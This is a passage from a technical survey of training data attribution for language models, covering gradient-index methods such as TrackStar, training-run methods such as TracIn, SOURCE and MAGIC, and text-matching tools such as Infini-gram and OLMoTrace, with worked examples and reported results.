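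Mean reciprocal rank measures whether a method finds supporting documents, which need not be the influential ones. But TRAK did poorly on influence too, since one further training step on the sentences it ranked highest slightly lowered the probability of the right answer.

The collapse weakens the simple version of the sampling argument. Scoring every document guarantees that the right ones are among the candidates, but it also adds millions of wrong ones that can outrank them.

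### TrackStar, term by term

TrackStar is the method that Chang and colleagues built for the full corpus. It turns each passage, and each query, into a short vector:

G(z) = R^(−1/2) P (∇L(z) / √V)

The score is the dot product of the two vectors after scaling each to length 1. Every step except the projection P addresses a different reason that irrelevant passages get high scores.

A few parameters have unusually large gradients on almost every text, and they can dominate the dot product. The optimizer, the part of the training software that updates the parameters, already keeps a running estimate V of each parameter's average squared gradient, called the second moment. Dividing each parameter's gradient by √V puts all parameters on a similar scale. The division has to come before the projection, because the projection mixes every parameter into every coordinate and would spread an outlier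 across all of them.

The projection, P, makes the vectors short enough to store. Chang and colleagues group the 32 layers of their largest model into eight blocks and keep the attention and MLP parameters separate, which gives 16 groups. A two-sided projection reduces each group to 64 × 64 numbers, for a total of 65,536 per passage. They use all the parameters except the token embeddings, whereas Grosse and colleagues used only the MLP layers.

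**R, the mixed curvature.** With a matrix R computed only from training passages, as in TRAK, the top results often imitated the wording of the question. A query of the form "X is located in the following country:" attracted passages with similar phrasing, whatever they were about. Chang and colleagues therefore mixed in a second matrix, computed from the queries themselves:

R = λ R_eval + (1 − λ) R_train

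Directions that all the queries share, such as the question template, then count for less. They set λ so that this affects roughly the 1,000 strongest of the 65,536 directions, which required a λ of 0.90 for the Wikipedia sentences and 0.99 for C4. Using R_eval alone would give too much weight to directions that are merely rare among the queries. A single open-ended query has no shared template to suppress, so in that case they use only R_train.

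Long or repetitive passages have large gradients, so they score highly against almost any query. Unit normalisation removes the effect of gradient size by scaling each vector to length 1. For example, if the query's vector is (0.6, 0.8), a short relevant passage with the vector (3, 4) has a dot product of 5, and a long irrelevant one with the vector (30, 0) has 18. After normalisation, the scores are 1.0 and 0.6, and the relevant passage ranks first.

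After normalisation, the score is closer to a measure of how specific a passage's effect was to this query, and it no longer estimates how much the passage changed the model. That suits a search for the source of one claim, but it makes it harder to justify adding up scores to predict the effect of removing many documents.

Chang and colleagues removed the corrections in turn to see what each one contributes. These are their results on the 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences:

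| Corrections, in addition to projection | Mean reciprocal rank | Queries with a supporting sentence in the top 10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.064 | 11.4% |
| Unit normalisation | 0.266 | 35.8% |
| Unit normalisation, R_train | 0.290 | 39.9% |
| Unit normalisation, V | 0.300 | 41.3% |
| Unit normalisation, V, R_train | 0.295 | 40.6% |
| Unit normalisation, V, mixed R (TrackStar) | 0.365 | 49.6% |

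Normalisation matters most. V and R_train are largely redundant because both correct for directions with large gradients. Most of the remaining gain comes from the mixed R.

In a search of all 365 million passages in C4, the top 10 results included one that states the fact for 51.5% of queries, although plain word matching did better. The template problem remained. For example, the top passage for "Disneyland is named after:" began "Gerlaw City is named after Robert Gerlaw".

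### The size of the index

An index that stores 65,536 numbers for each of 365 million passages, at 4 bytes per number, takes up about 96 terabytes. Chang and colleagues report 87TB, which matches if they used binary units. A binary terabyte is 2⁴⁰ bytes, about 10% more than a trillion.

That is about 120,000 times smaller than the uncompressed gradients, but still around 300 times the size of the corpus, which takes up 0.32 terabytes at two bytes per token. The same index for the 1.26 billion unique documents behind Olmo 3 would need about 330 terabytes. A large company could store this easily, but many university groups could not.

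Storage is also why Chang and colleagues stopped at 65,536 dimensions. Doubling the dimensions doubles the size of the index and the time to compare a query with every passage.

### Storing gradients or streaming them

Chang and colleagues released their queries and results, but TrackStar had no open implementation until Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues published one in *Bergson* (2026). Their library can build the kind of index described above and search it approximately, which avoids comparing each query with every stored vector.

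The library can also work without an index by streaming the corpus past a fixed batch of queries, much as Grosse and colleagues did, and saving only the scores. This takes almost no storage and loses no information to projection, but a new query requires another pass over the corpus. Streaming may be the better choice for a few hundred queries known in advance, but an index is better when queries keep arriving.

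Quirke and colleagues also measured the loss of accuracy. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on Wikipedia text and retrained it 400 times on subsets of the data. TrackStar, with 1,024 numbers per module, had a linear datamodeling score of 0.184, compared with 0.257 for EK-FAC without compression. Methods that follow the training run did better than both. Quirke and colleagues consider TrackStar's lower score consistent with its compression, although TrackStar and EK-FAC also differ in how they handle curvature and normalisation. Both scored every training document, so the test doesn't measure how much accuracy a method loses by leaving documents out.

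Collecting the gradients is becoming faster as well. *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses the fact that a layer's gradient can be stored either as a full matrix or as separate vectors a and g for each token. Both forms are exact. For the layer with 1,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs, the full matrix has 4 million entries and the vectors have 5,000 per token, so the vectors take less space for passages shorter than 800 tokens. However, comparing two gradients in vector form requires comparing every pair of tokens, which is slow for long passages. For each layer and operation, the library estimates the resources each form would need and uses the one that needs fewer.

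Liu and colleagues report that the software averaged 3.2 times the throughput of the fastest competing library, and they ran it on models of up to 110 billion parameters with four GPUs. Each speed test covered only 512 training sequences, so the results show faster processing per document but don't include a search of a full pretraining corpus.

### Scoring tokens instead of documents

A faster and larger index still has one vector per document, and a document's gradient sums the contributions of its tokens. Chang and colleagues noticed that this can give repetitive text a higher score. When the model was asked the language of the word "Présent" and wrongly answered English, one of the top passages repeated "this entry is only available in" followed by lists of languages that included English.

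In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a more general problem. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, an open-weight model, on invented facts, such as that a made-up function always returns the same value. The model could not have learned these facts anywhere else, so they knew which documents taught each one. They then varied one property of the data at a time and measured how many of a fact's N documents an attribution method ranked in its top N.

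With one document per fact, TRAK found about 90% of the documents. With 50 differently worded documents per fact, it found less than 10%, and EK-FAC fell from 70% to 45%. TrackStar and LoGra stayed below 35% throughout. When Yu and colleagues added distractors, documents that copied the format of the query but described an unrelated function, TRAK's success rate fell to nearly zero. Redundant documents and lookalikes are both common in web text, so these results suggest that the methods would do poorly on a real corpus.

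The per-token scores explain why. The evidence for a fact sits in a few tokens, and the rest of the document drowns it out. The loss makes this worse. For a token that the model predicts with probability p,

gradient of the ordinary loss = (1 − p) × gradient of the negative log-odds

When the model gives a token probability p = 0.99, the ordinary gradient is a hundredth of the gradient of the log-odds. So with the ordinary gradient, the better the model has learned the token that states the fact, the less that token adds to the document's score. Chang and colleagues suspected that this effect also explained the missing Munich passages. TRAK starts from the log-odds but then multiplies by 1 − p, which brings the problem back.

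Yu and colleagues used the log-odds gradient, which omits the 1 − p factor, and averaged only the highest-scoring tokens in each document. In a hard setting, with 50 documents per fact plus distractors, a plain dot product of gradients found 1% of the right documents. Using the top 10 tokens alone raised this to 30%, using log-odds alone raised it to 35%, and using both raised it to 100%. Across all their settings, the combination added an average of 35 percentage points for TrackStar and 72 for the plain dot product.

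A token's score is not the effect of deleting that token, because the model's activations at each position also reflect the text before it. Yu and colleagues therefore tested the log-odds change by retraining on an existing fact-tracing dataset without the documents each method ranked highest, then measuring how far accuracy fell. With this change, the fall for TRAK grew from 8% to 40%. Keeping only the top tokens made little difference in this test, at most six points in either direction.

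The log-odds change is convenient for anyone building an index because it only reweights tokens before the software adds them up and needs no extra storage. Choosing the top tokens depends on the query, so it cannot happen in advance, and storing a 65,536-number vector for every token of C4 would take about 42,000 terabytes. A researcher could instead use the index to shortlist documents and rescore them token by token, provided the shortlist includes the right ones.

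Yu and colleagues tested only fine-tuned models and single-token answers. The perfect score came from a set of 5,000 documents. TRAK also looked sound until Chang and colleagues tested it on 19.6 million documents.

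## The case for following the training run

Influence functions and gradient indexes usually score documents with the parameters of the finished model, which don't show when the model learned from a document or what it learned afterwards. Researchers who follow the training run argue that both affect how much of a document's influence remains at the end, so attribution requires data from the run itself.

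### The same document, early and late

A toy model has one parameter, θ, which starts at 0, and is trained on a corpus of two numbers, A = 6 and B = 2. The loss on each number is half the squared difference between θ and that number. Training takes one step on each number. The learning rate, which sets the size of a step, is 0.5, so each step moves θ halfway towards the number it is trained on.

| | A first, then B | B first, then A |
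|---|---|---|
| θ after the first step | 3 | 1 |
| θ after the second step | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Final θ if training skips A | 1 | 1 |
| Effect of A on the final θ | 1.5 | 2.5 |

When A comes first, it moves θ from 0 to 3, but the step on B then halves that contribution. When A comes second, θ is already closer to 6, so A moves it by only 2.5, but no later step reduces that contribution.

An influence function uses only the final value of θ. It estimates A's effect as 1.75 when A comes first and 1.25 when A comes second, but the true effect is larger when A comes second. The example puts influence functions at a disadvantage because two steps leave θ short of the minimum at 4, but pretraining also stops before reaching a minimum.

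In general, skipping a document z at step t changes the final parameters by approximately

ηₜ (I − ηH) ⋯ (I − ηH) ∇L(z, θₜ)

Each later step contributes one factor I − ηH, with that step's own learning rate η and curvature H. In the example H is 1, so every factor is 0.5. Hara and colleagues introduced this estimate in 2019 and called it SGD-influence. SGD, or stochastic gradient descent, is the plain form of training in which each step follows the gradient of a random batch.

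Unlike the leave-one-out effect, which averages over many training runs, this estimate measures the effect of removing document z from a single run. The starting values and the order of the data stay fixed, so random differences between runs don't interfere, but the answer applies to that particular run.

### TracIn

The simplest method credits a document with the fall in the query's loss during the steps that used it. Pruthi, Liu and colleagues named it TracIn in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (2020). The credits of all the documents add up to the total fall in the query's loss over training.

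Suppose the query is the number 10 and A comes first. The query's loss starts at 50. The step on A lowers it by 25.5 and the step on B raises it by 3.6, which leaves 28.1. Without A, the loss would have ended at 40.5, so A's actual effect is a reduction of 12.4. TracIn credits A with the full 25.5, about twice the actual effect, because it doesn't subtract the part that B later undid. When A comes second, no later step changes its effect, so TracIn's credit of 19.4 equals the actual effect.

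The ideal version requires the query during training, when nobody usually knows it. Pruthi and colleagues therefore approximate it afterwards from k saved checkpoints θ₁ to θₖ:

TracIn(z, q) ≈ Σᵢ ηᵢ ∇L(z, θᵢ) · ∇L(q, θᵢ)

The checkpoint version of TracIn estimates a document's influence on a query by adding up the dot products of their gradients across checkpoints, each weighted by the learning rate. It assumes small steps, plain SGD and a constant learning rate between checkpoints. The ideal version assumes one-document batches and SGD without momentum, which Hammoudeh and Lowd call unrealistic in their survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022).

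The formula also assumes that training uses every document exactly once between one checkpoint and the next. That fits an image classifier that goes through its dataset hundreds of times, but in pretraining a model may see a document only once. The score then measures what the document would have contributed if the model had seen it at every checkpoint. Pruthi and colleagues accept this reading, and regard ignoring the data order as an improvement because the order changes from run to run. But the usual form of TracIn therefore discards the information that motivates following the run. A researcher who knows when the model saw the document can avoid this by using only the checkpoint nearest to that point.

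Pruthi and colleagues tested TracIn by giving wrong labels to 10% of the training images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. They ranked the images by each one's estimated influence on its own loss. The top 20% of TracIn's ranking contained more than 80% of the mislabelled images, compared with less than 50% for influence functions. Both methods used only the last layer. The errors found varied by checkpoint, with more mislabelled deer and frogs at the 30th and more mislabelled trucks at the 150th.

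TracIn needs only the gradients at each checkpoint, not the inverse curvature. Storing compressed gradients from every checkpoint lets it serve any number of queries, but the index grows in proportion to the number of checkpoints. With six checkpoints, the 96-terabyte index of C4 would grow to nearly 580 terabytes.

### SOURCE

TracIn ignores the effect of later training steps, while SGD-influence needs the curvature at every one of them. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024) proposes a compromise called SOURCE, which divides training into a few segments and treats the average gradient and curvature as constant within each.

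The long product of factors then reduces to two short formulas. Consider a direction in which the loss has curvature σ, and a segment of K steps with average learning rate η:

- the share of an earlier contribution that survives the segment is e^(−ηKσ)
- a document's contribution from within the segment is its average gradient multiplied by (1 − e^(−ηKσ)) / σ, and divided by the number of documents

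Over a segment of 100 steps at a learning rate of 0.1, less than 0.01% of an earlier contribution survives in a steep direction (σ = 1), while about 90% survives in a flat one (σ = 0.01). In the flat direction, the segment multiplies the gradient by 9.5. An undamped influence function would multiply it by 1/σ, or 100, as if training had continued until it reached the minimum.

Damping has a similar effect. A damping value of 1/(ηK), here 0.1, would give a factor of 9.1. Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions approximate SOURCE with a single segment, and that the run's length and learning rate determine the damping, which Grosse and colleagues had set by hand.

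Separate segments also suit models trained in several phases. To trace a tuned model to its pretraining data, a researcher can make pretraining one segment and tuning another. The survival formula then estimates how much of a pretraining document's contribution remains after tuning. The multi-stage influence function of Bao and colleagues has a similar factor, but the researcher must choose a penalty strength α.

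Bae and colleagues ran SOURCE with six checkpoints in three segments. This takes about six times as much compute as EK-FAC influence functions, because the curvature and the document gradients have to be computed at every checkpoint. A variant that averages the parameters within each segment takes three times as much compute as EK-FAC. SOURCE can also process queries in batches, or use compressed gradients as TRAK does.

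The method needs checkpoints and learning rates, but not the exact step at which the model saw a document, because it averages over all the positions the document could have had within a segment. That makes it easier to use, but it can't distinguish a document seen early in a segment from one seen late in the same segment.

In tests on models of up to 120 million parameters, SOURCE had a higher linear datamodeling score than TracIn, TRAK and influence functions in nearly every task. Its advantage was clearest when Bae and colleagues stopped training after three passes through the data or trained on two datasets one after the other. The only language modelling test used GPT-2 and WikiText-2, a small collection of Wikipedia articles, so the results provide little evidence about how well SOURCE would work on a full pretraining run.

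### MAGIC

Ilyas and Engstrom's *MAGIC* (2025) avoids the averaging by differentiating exactly through a deterministic training run. It starts with the query's gradient at the final parameters and works backwards through the run. At each step it takes the dot product of this vector with the gradient of each document in the batch, then multiplies the vector by that step's factor, which is I − ηH for plain SGD. One backward pass scores every document in the corpus for one query, and each new query needs another pass.

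In the example, the derivative predicts that A lowers the query's loss by 11.3 when it comes first and 16.3 when it comes second. The actual reductions are 12.4 and 19.4. The derivative correctly predicts that A lowers the loss more when it comes second, but it underestimates both reductions, because an exact derivative describes the effect of a tiny change in a document's weight, and removing the document is a larger change.

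Each backward step requires the parameters as they were at that point in training. Saving them at every step is impractical. For the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, the parameters and the optimizer's two running averages take up about 144 gigabytes per step, or more than 20,000 terabytes for all 143,000 steps. Software can instead save some states and replay the training between them, but matching the original run requires the same data order, optimizer state and random seeds, and hardware that gives the same results each time.

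As far as Bae and colleagues knew in 2024, the largest model anyone had applied exact unrolling to had 300,000 parameters. Replaying makes unrolling possible for much larger models, but each backward step still takes more compute than the original training step. One query about the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model would take its training cluster longer than the 47 days that base training took.

### In-run data Shapley

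In-run data Shapley, which Wang, Mittal and colleagues published in 2025, computes the scores while the model trains. The Shapley value, from game theory, divides a payoff among players by averaging what each adds to every possible subset of the others. Earlier data Shapley methods treated training documents as the players and estimated their values by retraining on many subsets.

The in-run version applies the same idea to a single training step. The players are the documents in the batch, and the payoff is the fall in the query's loss. If the step is small, the documents' effects add up, so each document adds the same amount to any subset. Its Shapley value is then the dot product of its gradient and the query's gradient, multiplied by the learning rate and divided by the batch size. This is TracIn with the parameters at the actual step instead of a nearby checkpoint. Like TracIn, it leaves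 out how later steps change the contribution.

Training already computes most of what the method needs, and Matlin and colleagues describe the method's overhead as low. Liu and colleagues' library can capture each document's gradient inside an existing training loop, including the one in Ai2's OLMo code, without changing the loop. The method doesn't require saving checkpoints, seeds or optimizer states for later. Storing one score for each of Olmo 3's 1.26 billion unique documents would take about 5 gigabytes.

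The drawback is that the developer has to choose the queries before training. The scores can track a known target, such as performance on a mathematics test set, but they can't explain an unexpected answer that someone finds after release.

### How accurate the estimates are

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, compared estimates with the measured effect of skipping a document and repeating the rest of the run. They divided the errors into three kinds:

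- Configuration errors arise when the formula describes a different training procedure from the real one.
- Algorithm errors come from treating the effect of a document as a straight line.
- System errors come from rounding and from hardware that does not repeat calculations exactly.

The largest configuration error was the choice of optimizer. Most formulas assume SGD, but developers train nearly all modern language models with AdamW or similar optimizers. AdamW keeps running averages of the gradient and the squared gradient, and uses both in every update. A document's gradient enters both averages, so it also affects later updates. Deng and colleagues derived a formula, AdamW-influence, that tracks changes in the parameters and in both averages. It needs about three times the working memory and compute of the SGD formula.

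The table gives the rank correlations between estimated and measured effects for models that Deng and colleagues trained with AdamW.

| Model and training data | Learning rate | SGD formula | AdamW formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, handwritten digits | 0.001 | 0.075 | 0.205 |
| Small network, handwritten digits | 0.00001 | 0.715 | 0.786 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.0001 | 0.372 | 0.734 |
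| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.00001 | 0.480 | 0.842 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, instruction data | 0.000006 | 0.156 | 0.276 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, instruction data | 0.0000005 | 0.330 | 0.665 |

Matching the formula to the optimizer helped in every case. When Deng and colleagues trained the small digit networks with SGD, the SGD formula worked better, so the gain comes from describing the training correctly, not from one formula being better in general.

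Most of the remaining error came from the straight-line approximation. This error grows with the learning rate, because larger steps take the model further from the point where the line is accurate. It also grows with the number of steps after the document, because each step adds its own error. For documents seen near the end of training on the digits, the new formula ranked those within a batch almost perfectly.

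That is a problem for this approach, since one reason to follow the run is to find out what early documents did. The runs were also very short. The GPT-2 result in the table comes from 48 training steps. In a version with longer passages, doubling the steps to 96 reduced the correlation from 0.67 to 0.33 at the higher learning rate, but only from 0.81 to 0.79 at the lower one. These figures can't safely be extrapolated to Pythia's 143,000 training steps.

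Deng and colleagues offer two remedies. The first is a formula that predicts the size of the error for each document without retraining. On two small networks trained on digits, its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.89 with the actual errors. A researcher could use it to identify the least reliable scores.

The second remedy is to estimate effects over fewer steps. When they used the scores to choose training data, the best number of steps to look ahead rose from 5 to 25 as the learning rate fell from 0.01 to 0.0001. A short window works for data selection, but it can't show how an early document affected the finished model. Their analysis also leaves out MAGIC, and their largest model had about 1 billion parameters.

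### Early and late data in Pythia

*Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues, 2026) examines whether the kind of data that matters changes during a real pretraining run. The study used 18 training runs from Pythia and PolyPythias, a set of repeated Pythia runs with different random seeds. The models had between 70 million and 12 billion parameters.

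They did not use a query. Instead, they measured how far a document's update moved the model towards its final parameters:

contribution = (squared distance before the update) − (squared distance after it)

In the example with A first, the final θ is 2.5. The step on A reduces the squared distance to this value from 6.25 to 0.25, so A contributes 6. B contributes the remaining 0.25. A document that moves the model away from its final parameters has a negative contribution.

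Nishida and colleagues sampled 1,000 of the sequences that the model saw in each interval between checkpoints. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, the average contribution was highest around step 40,000. Negative contributions were rare before step 70,000, at about 1% or less, and rose to 8% to 10% near the end. The fifth of the text that the largest Pythia model predicts worst accounted for about 20% of the total early on and 25% in the middle of training.

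They also compared 26 subject areas, with equal numbers of sequences from each. In the first half of training, science and computing texts were common among the lowest contributors. Later, these texts became more common among the highest contributors, while books and literature became more common among the lowest. The pattern was broadly similar across model sizes and random seeds, although changing the data order affected it more than changing the starting parameters.

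This approach uses the gradient at the nearest earlier checkpoint instead of at the actual step. Nishida and colleagues tested that substitution by rerunning parts of the 70-million-parameter model's training and saving every step. The correlation between the estimated and exact contributions was 0.62 early in training, 0.81 in the middle and 0.95 late. As in Deng and colleagues' results, the estimates are least reliable for early data. The approach also assumes SGD, although Pythia's training used an adaptive optimizer.

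A training step can move the model towards its final parameters without teaching it anything useful. The measure also depends on where the run ended, and using a much earlier checkpoint as the endpoint gave very different rankings. When Nishida and colleagues used TracIn-style scores for specific subjects instead, the shift from literature to science did not appear consistently. Early in training, the most influential texts tended to come from the same subject as the test text.

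The in-run data Shapley results also concern a specific target, mathematics. According to Nishida and colleagues, Wang and colleagues found that general web text contributed most early in training and less later, while scientific papers and code had disproportionately high value. Both studies support the view that influence depends on the stage of training, but neither team removed the data and retrained the model to confirm it.

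### The cost and the missing records

The main objection is that these methods need the most compute for the largest models. A gradient pass over a whole corpus takes about as much compute as pretraining, and SOURCE with six checkpoints needs about six passes. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, six passes would occupy the cluster that trained it for more than nine months. A researcher who knows when the model saw each document can use one nearby checkpoint per document, which reduces TracIn to about one pass.

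Matlin and colleagues agree that the training path contains information that a final checkpoint lacks, but they consider it an open question which practical decisions depend on that information.

Another objection is that outsiders rarely have the necessary records, which differ by method:

| Method | Checkpoints | Data order | Optimizer state | Seeds | When queries can be chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
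| TracIn | Several | Only to use a document's actual position | No | No | After training |
| SOURCE | Several | Only which phase used the document | For adaptive optimizers | No | After training |
| MAGIC | Enough to replay the run | Yes | Yes | Yes | After training, one pass each |
| In-run data Shapley | None | None | None | None | Before training |

Keeping checkpoints takes a developer little storage. All 154 published checkpoints of the largest Pythia model would take up about 7 terabytes at four bytes per parameter. Pythia's checkpoints are at step 0, at steps that double from 1 to 512, and then at every thousandth step up to 143,000. Researchers can use the published data order to find which two checkpoints a sequence falls between, but an interval of a thousand steps contains about a million sequences of 2,048 tokens. PolyPythias provides the same number of checkpoints for each of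 its runs, so researchers can check whether a pattern depends on the random seed.

The training mix and checkpoints that Ai2 released for Olmo 3 are enough for TracIn or SOURCE. MAGIC also needs the data order, optimizer states, seeds, and a way to reproduce the original calculations. With the Instella-MoE checkpoints, a researcher could compare the major stages of training but not follow the changes within a stage.

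Most developers publish much less, and for open-weight models with private data, only the developer can follow the training run.

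## The case for searching the corpus for matching text

Readers have to take an influence score on trust. They can't tell from the Amsterdam Baroque Orchestra entry, which ranked first for "Germany", whether the ranking is right. Other researchers prefer evidence that a user can check at once. They search the corpus for passages that share wording with the model's answer and show them to the user, without claiming that those passages changed the model. At best, such a passage is a corroborative attribution, meaning that it supports the answer.

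Searching text requires the corpus itself, but it needs no gradients, curvature estimates or checkpoints, and the workload doesn't grow with the size of the model. The same search works on pretraining and post-training data, whereas Bao and colleagues needed a special formula to trace a tuned model back to its pretraining data.

### Looking up a phrase

Reading trillions of tokens from start to end for every phrase would take far too long. In *Infini-gram* (2024), Liu, Min and colleagues avoid this with a suffix array, which lists every position in the corpus, sorted by the text that begins there. Take a corpus of ten tokens, numbered from 1:

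Munich is in Germany . Vienna is in Austria .

Its suffix array, with full stops sorted before letters, looks like this:

| Row | Position | Text from that position onwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | . |
| 2 | 5 | . Vienna is in Austria . |
| 3 | 9 | Austria . |
| 4 | 4 | Germany . Vienna is in Austria . |
| 5 | 8 | in Austria . |
| 6 | 3 | in Germany . Vienna is in Austria . |
| 7 | 7 | is in Austria . |
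| 8 | 2 | is in Germany . Vienna is in Austria . |
| 9 | 1 | Munich is in Germany . Vienna is in Austria . |
| 10 | 6 | Vienna is in Austria . |

Sorting puts all the occurrences of a phrase next to each other. To count "is in", the software only has to find the first and last rows that begin with it, rows 7 and 8. The phrase occurs twice, at positions 7 and 2. The software finds these rows by comparing the phrase with the middle of the list, discarding the half that cannot contain it, and repeating. Ten rows take at most four comparisons, and 4.6 trillion rows take about 42, because doubling the corpus adds only one comparison.

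The index stores seven bytes per token, two for the text and five for a position. An index of C4's 160 billion tokens would therefore take up about 1.1 terabytes, compared with 96 terabytes for the TrackStar gradient index. Liu and colleagues built an index of RedPajama, a public corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, in about two days on one machine. Counting how often a phrase occurs in the corpus takes less than 20 milliseconds on average, however long or common the phrase is. The index can stay on disk, and the search needs no graphics processor.

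### From a response to a list of documents

In *OLMoTrace* (2025), Liu, Blanton and colleagues turned this search engine into a public tool for Ai2's OLMo models. For the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, the tool searches 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens, including the post-training data. When the user presses a button below the model's response, the software works through five steps.

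It first finds the maximal matching spans, which are runs of tokens in the response that occur word for word in the corpus and are not part of a longer matching run. A span cannot contain a full stop or line break except at its end, and it cannot begin or end in the middle of a word.

Suppose the response is "Munich is in Austria" and the corpus is the one in the table. The software runs one search starting at each word of the response. The first search, for the whole response, finds no match, but the response would fall between rows 8 and 9. Because the list is sorted, one of those two rows must share the longest opening with the response. Row 9 shares "Munich is in". The search from the second word finds "is in Austria" in row 7. The matches from the last two words, "in Austria" and "Austria", lie inside that span, so the software drops them. That leaves two maximal spans, "Munich is in"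 and "is in Austria".

A response of several hundred tokens contains many such spans, most of them ordinary phrases. The second step keeps the least probable ones, about one for every 20 tokens of the response. The software estimates a span's probability by multiplying the corpus frequencies of its tokens. A span of two rare tokens that each make up a millionth of the corpus (estimated probability 10⁻¹²) therefore ranks above a span of four common tokens that each make up 1% of it (10⁻⁸).

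In the third step, the software retrieves up to ten documents for each span, choosing at random if more than ten contain it. In the fourth, it merges overlapping spans into one highlight and combines extracts from the same document. In the last step, it uses BM25 to rank the documents by the words they share with the combined prompt and response, and colour-codes them as high, medium or low relevance. The user sees 80 tokens around each match and can open a longer extract. Most pretraining documents come with the address of the original web page.

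The merging step can mislead users. In a longer response, both spans from the Munich example could pass the filter. Because they overlap, the tool would highlight all of "Munich is in Austria", a false sentence that the corpus contradicts. Ai2's April 2025 launch post, *Going beyond open data*, warns that a highlighted passage may not appear in full in any single document.

Liu and colleagues timed the first three steps, which take most of the compute, on 98 conversations from Ai2's internal use of the models. The responses averaged 458 tokens, and the three steps took an average of 4.46 seconds per response. The tool ran on a single machine with 40 terabytes of disk space and no graphics processors.

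### How relevant the documents are

To test whether the retrieved documents are useful, a human expert rated the top five for each of the same 98 conversations on a scale from 0 to 3. For a question about the symptoms of breast cancer, a document on heart attack symptoms would get 0, one on cancer in general 1, one on a side effect of breast cancer treatment 2, and one on a symptom specific to breast cancer 3.

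| Setting and judge | Average score, first document | Average score, top five | Share of top five scoring 2 or 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version, human expert | 1.90 | 1.43 | 46.2% |
| Early version, GPT-4o | 1.73 | 1.28 | 47.0% |
| Final version, GPT-4o | 1.82 | 1.50 | 55.1% |

The expert rated only an early version of the tool. Liu and colleagues then switched to OpenAI's GPT-4o, whose scores had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the expert's. They used its ratings to choose between settings. For example, ranking spans by rarity instead of length raised the average rating for the top five documents from 1.37 to 1.44. Because they used GPT-4o's ratings both to choose settings and to evaluate the result, the final figures may be slightly too favourable.

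Even so, almost half of the top five documents were off topic or too general. The ratings also only measure whether a document is about the same subject as the conversation, not whether it supports the response or influenced the model.

### Uses, and the question of cause

Liu and colleagues suggest three uses, the simplest of which is checking facts. In their example, the model wrote that the Space Needle in Seattle was built for the 1962 World's Fair, and the tool found the same words in ten training documents. A user can open the original pages and decide whether to trust them. The match alone is weak evidence that the claim is true, since a false sentence repeated on many websites would also match many documents.

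The second use is finding where an apparently creative phrase comes from. The model wrote a story in the style of Tolkien that included "I'm going on an adventure", and the tool found the phrase in a piece of fan fiction about hobbits.

The third use is tracing arithmetic. The model correctly solved a problem from a 2024 mathematics competition. One line of its solution, calculating that there are 210 ways to choose 4 things from 10, appeared word for word in the post-training data. The launch post concludes that the model could easily have memorised the line. But a model that had learned how to do such calculations would write the same line, so the match doesn't show which happened. The match also covers only one step of the solution, not the reasoning that led to it.

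The launch post also describes a case where the tool helped developers decide what to change. The 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model gave August 2023 as its knowledge cutoff, although its pretraining data ended in December 2022. The tool found post-training examples that contained the August 2023 date, and Ai2 removed text with such dates from the post-training data of the 32-billion-parameter model. The diagnosis is plausible, and a gradient index of only the pretraining corpus would have missed those examples. The post doesn't report whether the larger model still gave the wrong date. Testing the diagnosis would also require comparing two models that differ only in those examples.

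Liu and colleagues write that users should not interpret a retrieved document as a cause of the response, or as evidence or a citation for it. They still chose matching text on the heuristic that similar training examples are likely to be influential. They also warn that the tool makes copyrighted, personal and toxic material in the corpus easier to find.

### Olmo 3 and an independent trial

Ai2 extended the tool to Olmo 3 in November 2025. At seven bytes per token, an index of the 5.9-trillion-token pretraining mix would take about 41 terabytes. Ai2 wrote in its announcement that users can see "not only what the model is doing, but why". That claim goes further than the warning in the OLMoTrace paper allows, and a text match doesn't support it.

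Two days later, the programmer Simon Willison published a trial of the tool in *Olmo 3 is a fully open LLM* (2025). He asked the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model to write a conference biography of him, and it wrongly claimed that he had co-founded Cohere and worked at Anthropic. Willison found that none of the matched documents had anything to do with him. One matched phrase, "is a software engineer and entrepreneur based in", came from a document about another person. The tool had traced the standard wording of a biography but not the false claims.

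This was only one test, but *Infini-gram* gives a reason to expect such results. Liu and colleagues compared human-written documents from the Pile's validation set with its 360 billion training tokens, after removing training documents that overlapped heavily with the test text. At the median token, the six tokens before it occurred together somewhere in the training data. The people who wrote these documents had not copied from the Pile, so a six-token match is weak evidence that a model did. Liu and colleagues also found that Llama 2's text was most similar to human text in this respect when the model used nucleus sampling, a common method that picks each token at random from the most likely candidates. When the model always chose the most likely token, its matches were longer, which could be a sign of memorisation.

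They also used the corpus to predict the next token, by finding the longest run of preceding tokens that occurs in the corpus and checking which token usually follows it. This worked well for common phrases and for completing names, but poorly for facts. Matching text may therefore reveal more about a model's phrasing than about its knowledge.

### Documents that share no wording

Exact matching also misses documents that use different words. A page stating that "the Bavarian capital lies in the south of Germany" supports the answer that Munich is in Germany, but they share no distinctive phrase. A German page about München shares even less with an English answer. A model may also learn a pattern from a document, as when the worked solution to one equation helps it solve another with different numbers. The catalogue entry for the Amsterdam orchestra would be an extreme case, if the estimate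 of its influence is right.

Code makes this problem easier to measure, because a researcher can change a program's wording without changing what it does. In *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets*, Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2026) took fragments of 7 to 480 tokens from a public code dataset and replaced some of the repeated words, such as variable and function names, with random strings. A method then had to find the original snippet among 100,000. Because each fragment came from a known snippet, the researchers could calculate the mean reciprocal rank.

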